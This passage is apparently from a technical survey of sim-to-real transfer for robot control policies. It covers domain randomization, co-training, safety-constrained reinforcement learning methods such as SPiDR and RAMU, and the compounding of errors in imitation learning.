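According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), the known theoretical bounds on the gap under domain randomization all assume a finite set of possible actions. Most robots choose from a continuous range of forces or positions, so these bounds give only limited reassurance.

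### Whether to measure or to randomize

Time on the real robot is scarce, so it matters how useful measurements on it are. In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) studied this entirely in simulation, using a motorised pendulum. A second simulator with hidden parameters stood in for the real robot. The developer's initial guess was a mass of 1 kg and a length of 1 m, while the true values were 2 kg and 1.5 m.

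The score in this task is a sum of penalties, so numbers closer to zero are better. Policies trained on the initial guess averaged −771. Ten measurement runs raised the average to −344, and further runs hardly improved it. Once any measurements were available, randomizing around the estimate lowered the score, by between 165 and 198 points for the widest band. Rizvi and Tomar also randomized over the whole plausible range without measuring anything. This range included the true pendulum, yet the average was −749. They explain that a single policy for every plausible pendulum is mediocre on any particular one.

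The test favours measurement because only two numbers were unknown and the developer had the correct equations. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomization to be more useful when the simulator leaves something out, as it usually does with real robots. Even in their test, randomization helped when the initial guess was very far off and there were no measurements. They also concede that policies trained on a wide range of values may have needed longer training.

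*Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) reports that teams using reinforcement learning on hardware have also turned away from heavy randomization because it makes policies too conservative, and that they now put more effort into identifying the system and estimating its state. PACE, for example, randomizes pushes, ground friction and terrain but leaves the robot's own dynamics fixed. Its developers credit this with a straighter-kneed walk that uses 32% less energy for a given weight and distance than an earlier ANYmal. That robot was an older model, so training may not account for the whole saving.

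### Adapting while the robot is running

A policy that can infer what kind of mug it is holding does not have to use the same grip for every mug. The simulator contains the true friction and mass, which are never available to the real robot. Training can use this privileged information in two stages.

In the first stage, a network $e$ compresses the true parameters $\xi$ into a short code $z = e(\xi)$. The policy receives this code along with its normal observations and learns to act on it. In the second stage, another network $\phi$ learns to estimate the code from recent sensor readings and actions:

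$$\hat z_t = \phi(o_{t-k:t},\, a_{t-k:t-1}), \qquad \min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\|\hat z_t - z_t\|^2\right]$$

On the real robot, the policy uses the estimate $\hat z_t$. Rapid motor adaptation, a well-known method for legged robots, works this way. Teacher-student training is similar. A teacher policy learns with the privileged information, and then a student that receives only realistic sensor data learns to imitate the teacher's actions. Aljalbout and colleagues describe work published in 2024 in which Radosavovic and others trained a humanoid to walk by combining imitation of the teacher with reinforcement learning.

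An adaptive policy could start by gripping the mug at 3 N, detect the first slip through the robot's finger sensors and tighten to 5 N. It could hold a light paper cup at 3 N throughout. But a robot can often estimate friction only once something slips, so it has to begin failing before it can adapt. That is acceptable when a mug slides by a millimetre, but less so when a humanoid steps onto ice while carrying a load.

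The estimate can also be wrong. If two worlds produce the same readings, as with the heavy block and the rough one, the history can't distinguish them. And if the real cause is something the simulator never included, $\phi$ still outputs the code for some simulated world with similar readings.

Hardware evidence matters here because the real robot's readings differ from the simulated ones on which $\phi$ was trained. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* notes that one such approach did well in simulation but that its developers never tried it on a physical system. The walking humanoid shows that teacher-student training can work on a real machine. Its success alone doesn't show how much adaptation helped, because the simulated training may have produced a gait that was robust without it. Measuring adaptation's contribution would require running the same robot with adaptation switched off.

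### Mixing simulated and real data

Co-training puts simulated and real demonstrations into the same training set. *HyperSim* (2026) writes the quantity to minimise as

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}$$

where each $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the policy imitates one set of demonstrations, and $\alpha$ is the probability of drawing a training example from simulation. Simulated demonstrations are cheap and usually far more numerous, so without such a weight they would swamp the real ones. In one study of robots pushing objects, which *Physical AI* summarises, mixing the two sources worked better than training first in simulation and then on real data.

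In one of the more careful hardware tests, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026, *Getting Out and Getting Back*) had a robot arm with a five-fingered hand pick objects off a moving conveyor belt and sort them by colour. A policy trained on 100 real demonstrations succeeded in 26 of 50 trials. Adding about 1,500 simulated demonstrations raised this to 43 of 50. About half the trials used objects, lighting or belt speeds that appeared in the simulated demonstrations but not in the real ones, so the gain came partly from covering conditions that the developers already knew they would test.

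The quality of the simulation made a large difference. Liu and colleagues independently varied how closely the simulator matched the real cameras, objects and motors, and how closely the simulated movements resembled human ones. When neither matched well, the success rate was 58%, only slightly above the 52% for real data alone. On average, a closer match between the simulator and the real setup added 18 percentage points, and more human-like movement added 10. Many of the confidence intervals overlap, although those for 26 and 43 successes do not. The company Industrial Next ran the experiment on its own equipment and tested only one task.

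Liu and colleagues also saw policies change their style of movement mid-rollout. In one case, the robot approached an object as a human demonstrator would and missed it. It then accelerated backwards along the belt and caught the object, using the faster, more direct motion typical of the simulated demonstrations. The real data contained few such recoveries because the developers had discarded failed attempts. A worker who had only seen the robot's slower movements would not have expected this one, and it came from the simulated data, which is the part of the training data least certain to match reality. In other rollouts, the robot failed to let go of the object or missed the bin.

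Smaller experiments have had similar results. In *V-CAGE* (2026), a two-armed robot had to put four blocks on a plate. Trained on ten real demonstrations, it succeeded in 4 of 20 trials (20%). With 250 simulated demonstrations added, it succeeded in 11 of 20 (55%). The improvement is encouraging, but its size is uncertain with so few trials, and the robot still failed nearly half the time.

Co-training can also use reinforcement learning. The policy is trained in simulation, while real demonstrations keep it from drifting towards behaviour that works only in simulation. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that this method succeeded in 42.5% of attempts at a real peg-insertion task, compared with 32.5% for co-training by imitation alone.

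### Correcting the robot after transfer

Some errors only become apparent on the real robot, and a person watching may know how to fix them without knowing what was wrong with the simulator. TRANSIC, a method that researchers at Stanford presented in 2024, makes use of this. An operator watches a simulation-trained policy run on a real arm and takes over by remote control when it is about to fail. The computer records the situation, the policy's action and the person's. A second network then learns the difference between the two actions, and the robot executes

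$$a_t = a_t^{\text{sim}} + g_t\,\Delta a_t$$

where $a_t^{\text{sim}}$ is the original policy's action, $\Delta a_t$ the learned correction and $g_t$ a learned switch that is 1 when a correction seems necessary and 0 otherwise. The original policy stays unchanged, so skills that already transferred well are not lost. The method was designed for contact-heavy work such as assembling furniture.

The operator would tighten the grip whenever the mug started to slip, and the second network would learn when to add force. Nobody has to measure the friction or work out which parameter was wrong. But the corrections cover only the failures that occurred while someone was watching. A rare and dangerous failure may never have come up, or may have happened too fast for the operator to react. The switch is also learned, so it can fail to turn on in an unfamiliar scene.

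Developers also correct policies that were not trained in simulation. Physical Intelligence trained π*0.6 on such corrections, demonstrations and the model's own attempts, so its improvement cannot be attributed to the corrections alone.

### When a simpler simulator transfers better

A less accurate simulator can sometimes produce a better policy. In Truong and colleagues' experiment, the Spot robot did best with a policy trained without any leg physics. But Liu and colleagues later found that a better-matched simulator helped considerably when a robot hand had to grasp moving objects. They also cite two studies that disagree about which kind of accuracy matters more. In one, on pushing objects, errors in the physics did more harm than errors in the images, and small visual differences sometimes helped. In the other, which transferred VLAs without real training data, realistic images mattered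 more than accurate contact parameters.

These results are consistent if simulation accuracy matters mainly for whatever the policy has to control. Spot's policy left the legs to the manufacturer's controller, so it had little to gain from simulated leg physics. Control can't be divided this way when fingers are manipulating a moving object. Aljalbout and colleagues cite some support from research on planning with learned models of physics, in which a model that was accurate near high-scoring behaviour outperformed one that was uniformly accurate.

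Simulator detail can also hinder learning. *Too Much of a Good Thing* argues that training does not always find good behaviour in a highly realistic simulator, although developers assume it will. Teams may then be stuck with one validated simulator, whose limitations restrict what they can try.

### Why walking transfers better than handling objects

Walking policies now transfer from simulation to real robots fairly routinely. Seo and colleagues transferred theirs to two humanoids, and Bjelonic and colleagues used PACE on more than ten robots besides their three main ones. But in manipulation, a 42.5% success rate at inserting a peg counts as an improvement. It is clear enough that walking transfers better, but it is hard to say by how much, because these figures do not come from a common test and researchers often demonstrate walking without counting failures.

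Kim and colleagues compare the safety problems of the two fields and list contact as central to both, so contact alone cannot explain the difference between them. Bao and colleagues write that small errors in modelling the ground's stiffness, friction or shape can topple a two-legged robot whose policy worked in simulation.

When a robot walks, most of the moving mass is its own body, which developers can measure once and use the results for every later policy. Bjelonic and colleagues took their measurements with the robot off the ground, and the resulting policies still walked on it. When a robot handles objects, much of the relevant physics depends on the object, and the next one may be heavier, softer or more slippery. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) tested the same policies in simulation and on a small real arm. A policy called GR00T N1.7 put an object into a bin in 9 of 9 simulated attempts but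 only 3 of 9 real ones, mainly because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and moved easily when the arm touched it.

Walking also tolerates more error than handling objects. If a foot lands a centimetre off, the next step can correct for it, but a peg a few millimetres out of line jams, and a robot can't undo crushing a cup. Many walking policies, including those trained with PACE, use no cameras, so errors in simulated images can't affect them. Policies that handle objects usually need a camera to find them.

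## Why a safety limit kept in simulation can be broken on hardware

The training methods described so far mainly train a robot to complete its task. A developer who also wants to limit harm can add a safety limit to the training problem and check in simulation that the policy stays within it. The real robot may still break the limit, even when the simulator is nearly right.

### Writing the limit into the training problem

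The standard formulation is a constrained Markov decision process. Besides the reward, the developer defines a cost $c(s,a)$, which is positive whenever something harmful or dangerous happens, and a budget $d$. Training then looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d$$

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) used this formulation for two real robots. One was a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal without hitting tyres in its way. Hitting a tyre incurred a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy, so faster crashes had higher costs, and every time step outside the arena incurred a cost of 1. The other was the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot. It incurred a cost of 1 for every time step with any joint in the outermost quarter of its range, because legs that swing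 too far can hit each other, which can damage the robot or make it fall.

A separate cost budget prevents the policy from making up for a collision by reaching the goal faster, as it could if the developer subtracted a penalty from the reward. But the budget applies to an average over many rollouts, so with a budget of 5 a policy may incur a cost of 100 in one rollout out of twenty and nothing in the others. The discount factor $\gamma$ also reduces the weight of later costs. With $\gamma$ = 0.99 and 50 actions a second, a collision ten seconds into a rollout counts for less than 1% of a collision at the start. Meeting the budget therefore doesn't guarantee a low violation rate, which the developer has to measure separately.

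### How the simulated cost comes out too low

Domain randomization adds another average, over simulated worlds. The constraint becomes $\mathbb{E}_\xi[C_\xi(\pi)] \le d$, where $C_\xi$ is the expected cost in a world with physical parameters $\xi$. Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 in nine simulated worlds and 20 in the tenth. The average is 2, which is within a limit of 5. If the real robot's conditions resemble the tenth world, its cost will be about 20, four times the limit.

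A developer could catch this by checking each simulated world separately. But As and colleagues construct an example where this check would not help, because all the simulated worlds are wrong in the same direction. The numbers below are added for illustration. A robot chooses once between two routes. Each route may lead either to a place where the robot earns 1 point of reward and incurs 1 point of cost on every later step, or to a place where it gets neither. In every simulated world, route A leads to the first place with probability 0.55 and route B with probability 0.50. In reality, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.55.

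With $\gamma$ = 0.9, the first place has a total discounted cost of 9. If the budget is 4.95, route A exactly meets it in simulation, at 9 × 0.55 = 4.95, and earns more than route B, so training picks route A. On the real robot, route A costs 9 × 0.60 = 5.4 and exceeds the budget, while route B would have stayed within it.

The simulators are off by just five percentage points, but that is enough to break the limit because reward and cost rise together. The policy with the highest reward therefore uses the whole cost budget and leaves no margin for error. Many real tasks have the same structure. For example, a race car that drives faster reaches its goal sooner but also hits the tyres harder.

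More varied training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In a simulated version of the race car task, As and colleagues widened the range of the throttle setting, which controls how fast the car can go, from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization still broke the safety limit in the test simulator.

### A bound on the real cost

How far the real cost can exceed the simulated one depends on how wrong the simulators are in the situations that the policy gets into. As and colleagues prove that

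$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_\xi\left[C_\xi(\pi)\right] + \mathbb{E}_\xi\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \xi,\pi}\left[\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\, D_W(T_\xi, T_{\text{real}})(s,a)\right]$$

The first term on the right is the average cost in simulation, which the developer can measure. The second is the largest amount by which the real cost can exceed that average.

$D_W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and the real next state. If both are deterministic, it is the distance between them. If they are random, it is the smallest average distance the simulated outcomes must be shifted to match the real ones. The inner expectation averages $D_W$ over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation.

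The factor $L$ measures how sensitive the future cost is to the robot's state. If moving the robot by one unit changes its expected future cost by at most 2, $L$ is 2. The factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ accounts for the length of the task. It is 9 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 99 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

The proof compares simulation and hardware one step at a time. Replacing simulated physics with real physics for a single step shifts the next state by $D_W$ on average, which changes the future cost by at most $L \cdot D_W$. Summing these changes over all steps, with later ones discounted, gives the second term.

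Suppose the simulated cost is 2, the budget is 5, $L$ = 2 and $\gamma$ = 0.99. If the simulators are off by 0.01 per step, the real cost is at most 2 + 99 × 2 × 0.01 = 3.98, which is within the budget. An error of 0.02 raises the bound to 5.96, so the formula no longer guarantees that the real cost will stay within the budget, though it might.

The bound is most useful when danger builds up gradually. A robot one millimetre from the top edge of a staircase has a very different future from one that has just stepped over it, so $L$ is very large there and the bound is almost uninformative. Collisions and dropped objects involve the same kind of threshold.

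### Charging the policy for uncertainty

SPiDR ("Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization"), by As and colleagues, turns the second term into an extra cost during training. Nobody knows $T_{\text{real}}$ exactly, so the method replaces the term's true value with the disagreement among several simulators.

At each step of a simulated rollout, the policy chooses an action $a$ in state $s$. One simulator carries it out as usual. A further $n$ simulators, each with different physical parameters, start from the same state, apply the same action and predict the next state. The algorithm computes the variance of these predictions for each component of the state, such as a joint angle or a speed, and adds the variances up to get $v(s,a)$. It then records the penalised cost

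$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\, v(s,a)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution. Any standard method for constrained problems can then train the policy, with $\tilde c$ in place of $c$ and the same budget.

Suppose four simulators predict a walking robot's forward speed after an action. For a slow step they predict 0.50, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.52 m/s, with a variance of 0.0001. For a sharp turn they predict 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 m/s, with a variance of 0.05. With $\lambda$ = 10, the slow step adds 0.001 to the cost and the turn adds 0.5. In the Go1 task, the turn would use half as much of the budget as a real joint violation, even if no joint came near its limit.

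The extra computation is modest. In three simulated tasks, eight simulators were enough to keep the test cost within the budget, and using up to 32 slowed training only slightly. In tests by As and colleagues of a cart balancing a pole, the disagreement peaked near the upright position, where a small push decides which way the pole falls. On a four-legged robot, the disagreement rose sharply as the robot stumbled or flipped over.

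A cruder alternative is to train with a smaller budget than the real one. As and colleagues tried this on the real race car, with training budgets as low as zero. The cost on the car fell but stayed above the limit, partly because the training method found no policy that met a budget of zero. A smaller budget also requires the same extra caution in every state, including those that the simulators model well.

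### Tests on a race car and a four-legged robot

As and colleagues trained all their policies in simulation, then tested each one in five trials on the real car or ten on the real Go1. On both robots, policies trained with ordinary domain randomization met the safety limit in simulation but broke it by a wide margin on hardware, while those trained with SPiDR stayed within it. The Go1 result held when they repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm.

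On the car, SPiDR's extra caution also helped it do the task better than the ordinary policies, which drove too fast and often overshot the goal. On the Go1, which had to follow commands to walk and turn at given speeds, both methods lost about the same amount of reward between simulation and reality.

These tests are good evidence that a limit kept in simulation can fail on hardware, because the failure was large and appeared on two very different machines. They are weaker evidence that SPiDR is safe. The Go1 did not fall in any of its 50 SPiDR trials, ten for each of five trained policies, but that result is still compatible with a true fall rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence. In addition, the Go1's cost measured joint angles, which are easy to record accurately but only indirectly related to harm.

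To choose $\lambda$, As and colleagues recommend starting on the real robot with a large value and lowering it until the measured cost comes close to the budget. On the car they tried zero and values from 45 to 65, and 45 met the limit with good performance. They call the method "zero-shot", meaning that it needs no real data to be safe, but that holds only if the first value is large enough. They expect developers to judge this from what they know about the simulator's accuracy. The later reductions use real trials to improve performance.

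### When all the simulators are wrong together

As and colleagues prove that a policy is safe on the real robot if it meets the budget with a penalty at least as large as the true one. The guarantee therefore depends on whether $\lambda v$ is large enough. They address this with a second theorem, which states that, with high probability,

$$\max_\xi D_W(T_\xi, T_{\text{real}}) \le A\,v + B\,\varepsilon + r_n$$

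Here $A$ and $B$ are constants, and the remainder $r_n$ shrinks as the number of simulators $n$ grows, but the term with $\varepsilon$ does not. That term represents the mismatch between the real physics and the whole family of simulators, which the theorem assumes is small. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures this mismatch, is infinite if reality can produce a next state that none of the simulators ever produces. The theorem also assumes that the simulators' predictions always differ at least slightly, which excludes the case where they all leave out the same effect and make the same wrong prediction.

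The theorem doesn't give a usable number for a real robot either. Its proof assumes finitely many states, and $r_n$ grows with the number of states. With eight simulators and only a thousand states, $r_n$ is over thirty times the largest distance between any two states. In their conference presentation, As and colleagues more modestly call ensemble disagreement "a good heuristic".

The heuristic can fail when a robot grips a paper cup. Suppose a full cup weighs 0.4 kg, every simulator treats it as rigid, and the friction coefficient varies from 0.3 to 0.8. At 3 N per finger, the cup slips in some simulators but not in others, so their predictions disagree and the penalty is high. At 7 N, it stays put in all of them and the penalty almost vanishes. The penalty therefore pushes the policy towards the firmer grip, which may crush the real cup, and raising $\lambda$ would strengthen that push.

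However, SPiDR can keep to a safety limit even when the training simulators share an omission. In the simulated race car task, the training simulators all ignored the forces between tyre and ground, while the test simulator included them along with detailed motor physics. SPiDR was the only method tested that kept to the limit. This is probably because the training simulators varied the throttle, so they disagreed most when the car was driving fast, which is also when tyre forces matter most. The penalty for disagreement therefore kept the car away from situations where the omission mattered, partly by coincidence. In the cup example, the disagreement and the hidden error occur at different grip forces, so the penalty does not have this effect.

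In six simulated tasks, including this one, As and colleagues used a second simulator as the "real" world, so they could compare the penalty $\lambda v$ with the actual shortfall in the simulated cost. On average, the penalty covered the shortfall in all six tasks, though only barely for a walking humanoid. Nobody can make this check in advance for a real robot.

### Planning for the worst case

Robust methods replace the average over worlds with the worst one. The developer specifies a set $\mathcal{U}$ of possible physics and requires

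$$\max_{T \in \mathcal{U}} C_T(\pi) \le d$$

In the example with ten worlds, the worst cost is 20, so this rule rejects the policy. Such problems are hard to solve, partly because the physics that is worst for the reward may differ from the physics that is worst for safety. For example, high friction might slow a robot down, while low friction makes it slip. These methods also usually require developers to change their training software considerably, according to As and colleagues.

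Queeney and Benosman proposed a compromise called RAMU in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). At every step, it gives extra weight to the possible physics that lead to bad outcomes, for both reward and cost. One such weighting averages the worst 20% of cases. For the total costs of the ten worlds, that average would be (20 + 0)/2 = 10, which is also over the budget. A policy can still pass this kind of test if its dangerous cases are rare or mild enough.

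*Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) compares RAMU with a stricter method designed for the worst case in a set of possible physics. Even the stricter method broke the safety limit in 13% of test environments, compared with 20% for RAMU, which earned slightly more reward.

RAMU and SPiDR performed about equally well in four simulated benchmark tasks. On the real Go1, according to As and colleagues, RAMU followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial. They ran RAMU with its default settings and in its published form, which trains in a single simulated world, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of risk weighting. They think RAMU fell mainly because it lacked domain randomization, and they suggest combining the two.

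Worst-case reasoning has also developed outside policy training. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) presents a planner that sets a four-legged robot's path and gait changes, allowing for the worst disturbance within a fixed bound. The real robot wove between poles and climbed a slope with two walking controllers. It finished in 17.9 seconds with a learned controller and 58.6 seconds with a conventional one, which followed the planner's speed commands less well. The safety guarantee holds only while the total error, including unmodelled physics and poor position estimates, stays within the bound. In tests before the hardware trials, rare breaches of the method's assumptions led to occasional collisions.

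A wide bound makes such breaches rarer but leaves the robot fewer places it can go. If the bound is wide enough to cover everything, the robot may have no acceptable plan.

### Adding a laboratory stage

Another approach is to train and test the robot in surroundings similar to those where it will be used. Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022) did this in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* for a four-legged robot that crosses furnished rooms using only a colour camera. The robot first practised in 500 simulated rooms with randomly placed furniture. It learned one policy for reaching the goal and a backup policy for avoiding obstacles, which takes over when a learned estimate predicts that the robot will come too close to something. In the second stage, "Lab", the robot continued training in more realistic rooms, with the backup policy already protecting it. Finally, the researchers used the robot in real rooms.

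The estimate concerns the most dangerous moment of a rollout, rather than costs added up over time as in a constrained Markov decision process, so safe behaviour at other times cannot offset a collision. It also learns from near misses, because its training signal is the distance to the nearest obstacle. Hsu and colleagues compared it with earlier methods that learn only from actual collisions. Across five kinds of laboratory room, it reduced safety violations by 4% to 77% during training and by 26% to 54% in later tests.

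The laboratory stage also provides a statistical guarantee. Let $\hat R$ be the average success rate in $N$ laboratory rooms, where a run counts as a success only if the robot reaches the goal without a collision. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected success rate $R$ in new rooms of the same kind satisfies

$$R \ge \hat R - \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \log(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}$$

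The robot picks its policy at random from a distribution, which is $P_0$ before the laboratory stage and $P$ after it. The term $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)$ measures how much that stage changed the distribution. A larger change weakens the guarantee, because the new policies may merely fit the laboratory rooms. Even when the term is zero, a guarantee with 99% confidence ($\delta$ = 0.01) is about 20 percentage points weaker than the laboratory result with 100 rooms, and about 7 points weaker with 1,000.

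Few developers have hundreds of real rooms, so Hsu and colleagues simulated the "Lab" too. The formula assumes that new rooms come from the same distribution as the laboratory ones, which is true of further simulated rooms but uncertain for real ones. Differences in lighting, camera images or how the robot moves could invalidate the guarantee.

Their lower bounds on success and safety were between 70% and 90%, and the results in new simulated rooms exceeded them. They also ran the robot three times in each of ten real indoor spaces and report that the results agreed with the guarantees, though thirty runs can reveal only a large drop in performance. A guarantee can also be valid even if the robot often collides. In the realistic simulated rooms, the robot succeeded in about 79% of runs with the best setting of the backup policy's threshold. Few runs were left unfinished, so most of the failures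 were collisions.

Work from 2026 still treats unmodelled physics as an open problem. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) argues that both domain randomization and robust safe training can perform poorly or remain risky when the real system behaves in ways the simulator left out, and proposes policies that adapt instead. The evidence is weaker still for robots that handle objects. In a survey of work up to April 2026, Kim and colleagues find limited support for the safety of methods that shape a manipulation policy's actions before the robot carries them out, and weak formal support for long tasks with a lot of contact.

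## How small errors grow while a robot acts

Policies trained only on real demonstrations avoid simulator errors, but they can still fail as their own small errors compound. The effect depends on how long the task is and whether the policy has learned to recover.

### One mistake in a thousand steps

Suppose a policy learns to copy a person's demonstrations of a task with $T$ steps. In the situations that the person reached, it chooses a different action from theirs with an average probability of $\varepsilon$ per step. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and $C(\pi)$ is the expected total. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost can grow with the square of the task's length:

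$$C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi_E) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy and $\pi_E$ the demonstrator's.

To see why, let $p_t$ be the probability of a mistake at step $t$, so that $p_1 + \dots + p_T = T\varepsilon$. Until its first mistake, the robot has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done. It is therefore still in a demonstrated kind of situation, and the probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $p_t$. After that, the robot may be somewhere that no demonstration covered, so the proof assumes the worst, a cost of 1 at every remaining step. There are never more than $T$ of these, so the extra cost is at most

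$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\,T = T^2\varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon$ = 0.001 and $T$ = 200, or four seconds at 50 actions a second, $T\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and $T^2\varepsilon$ is 40. If the robot recovered immediately from every mistake, it would lose 0.2 steps per rollout on average. If it never recovered and mistakes were equally likely at every step, it would lose about 19. It would lose the full 40 if it never recovered and all the mistakes fell on the first step. To average 0.001 mistakes per step, the policy would have to get that first step wrong in 20% of rollouts, and it would lose all 200 steps each time.

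An error rate measured on recorded demonstrations cannot distinguish these cases, because it doesn't show whether the robot can recover.

### Asking the expert about the robot's own mistakes

The quadratic growth comes from the lack of demonstrations that show how to recover. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) introduced DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), a way to collect such demonstrations. The developer trains a first policy on ordinary demonstrations and lets it run. An expert then supplies the right action for each situation the policy reached. The developer adds these examples to the dataset, retrains the policy on all of it and repeats the cycle.

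Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, they chose a track that floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. A policy trained on a human player's laps did not improve with more laps, because most of them were very similar. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each about one lap long, the policy never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The policy that copied it often got stuck against obstacles, because no demonstration had started there. DAgger's later rounds included such situations, and the policy learned to get out of them.

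DAgger aims for a policy that makes few mistakes in the situations it reaches itself. If its error rate there is $\varepsilon'$, then

$$C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi_E) + u\,T\varepsilon'$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With $u$ = 3 and $\varepsilon'$ = 0.001, the extra cost over 200 steps is at most 0.6. The proof starts with the expert in control of the whole rollout and hands over one more step at a time to the learned policy. Each handover adds at most $u\varepsilon'$ on average.

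For $\varepsilon'$ to be small, a single policy must be able to fit the examples from all the rounds, and the learning algorithm must be "no-regret", meaning that its average error over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. In theory, the number of rounds needed also grows roughly in proportion to $uT$, which could mean hundreds for a 200-step task, although 20 or fewer gave good results in the games.

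For physical safety, the most important assumption is that the expert can recover easily from a mistake. Ross and colleagues point out that $u$ can be as large as $T$, in which case the bound is quadratic again. If a robot nudges a mug out of place, an expert can push it back, but no expert can undo the damage if the robot smashes it. DAgger also has to let an imperfect policy make mistakes. These are harmless in a racing game, but near people or glass, someone has to stop the robot before it does damage.

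### When errors are distances

Counting each action as right or wrong works for a game with a few buttons, but a robot's joint can move to any angle, and a learned policy almost never outputs exactly the angle the demonstrator chose. Nearly every action then counts as an error, so $\varepsilon$ is close to 1 and the quadratic bound is useless. For a robot, it matters how large the errors are and whether they grow.

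Suppose the policy adds 1 mm of deviation at every step, and the robot's motion multiplies any existing deviation by $\rho$. Starting from zero,

$$e_{t+1} = \rho\,e_t + 1\text{ mm}, \qquad e_T = \frac{\rho^T - 1}{\rho - 1}\text{ mm} \quad (\rho \ne 1)$$

After 50 steps, which is one second on most of Physical Intelligence's robots, the deviation is about 1.16 m for $\rho$ = 1.1 and 50 mm for $\rho$ = 1. For $\rho$ = 0.9 it stays under 10 mm however long the robot runs.

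More accurate copying helps little when $\rho$ is above 1. At $\rho$ = 1.1, a deviation doubles about every seven steps, so halving the policy's error to 0.5 mm per step only delays the same deviation by about seven steps.

The value of $\rho$ depends on both the machine and the policy. If the machine alone would multiply a deviation by $a$, and the policy adds a correction of $k$ times the deviation, then $\rho = a + k$. A competent demonstrator chooses $k$ so that $\rho$ is small. But a policy can learn the right $k$ only from demonstrations in which deviations occur.

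### How copying can make a stable system unstable

In control theory, a system is stable if the effects of a disturbance die away. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that errors can grow exponentially even when a machine is stable both on its own and under the demonstrator's control. This happens because the learned policy can make the combined system unstable.

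Their proof uses two machines that look identical in the demonstrations. The numbers here come from their construction with its one free parameter set to 1/2. Each machine's state has two components. The relevant demonstrations contain deviations only in the second component, and the demonstrator responds to these in the same way on both machines. When a policy copies that response, the second component no longer affects the first. On machine 1, this removes the coupling that kept the machine stable when left alone. A deviation $x$ in the first component then becomes, one step later,

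$$(1.5 + k)\,x \;\text{ on machine 1}, \qquad (-0.875 + k)\,x \;\text{ on machine 2}$$

The demonstrator would use $k$ = −1.5 on machine 1 and $k$ = 0.875 on machine 2 to remove the deviation in a single step. The learned policy has no example of either correction and no information about which machine it is controlling. No single $k$ works for both machines. The best compromise, $k$ = −0.3125, makes the deviation grow by a factor of 1.1875 per step on either machine, or more than 5,000-fold in 50 steps.

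The initial deviation arises because the policy has to learn a curved function from a limited number of demonstrations. More demonstrations make this error smaller, but they contain no information about $k$.

In the full theorem, an algorithm can reduce the error on the demonstrations to the order of some small $\delta$. Over $T$ steps of actual control, however, the error in the worst case is at least of the order of

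$$\min\left\{1.05^T\,\delta,\; \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}$$

where $L$ and $M$ limit how steeply the policy's output can vary and how sharply it can curve. Over 200 steps, $1.05^T$ is about 17,000, so even a tiny $\delta$ can grow until it reaches the cap.

The theorem covers policies that vary smoothly, choose each action using only the current state, and either are deterministic or add random noise with the same distribution in every state. It applies to any method that learns such a policy from the demonstrations alone. Even a method that is also given the penalty for each action fails unless it can try actions on the machine.

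Other kinds of policy can avoid this problem. A policy with memory can use the machine's response to its first action to choose the right correction. A policy can also alternate between the two corrections, choose between them at random, or switch abruptly from one to the other as the deviation changes size. Action chunking, in which the robot executes several planned actions before taking another observation, also avoids the problem because later actions in a chunk do not depend on the current state. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise, can avoid it because their randomness can vary with the state.

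A policy that avoids exponential error growth in one constructed example may not avoid it on other tasks. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a weaker result for a broader class of random policies, whose error either grows exponentially or shrinks more slowly than $\delta$ as demonstrations are added. If the machine may be unstable on its own, the worst-case error grows exponentially for any policy that learns only from the demonstrator's ordinary runs.

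In simulations of the hard example, the error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while the error in actual control rose. Random actions did worse than the learned policies at first but better later, because the machine was stable when left alone. Simchowitz and colleagues designed this example to be difficult, and it doesn't measure how often real tasks behave this way. It shows that a developer can't check stability by testing a policy on recorded demonstrations.

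### Looking less often

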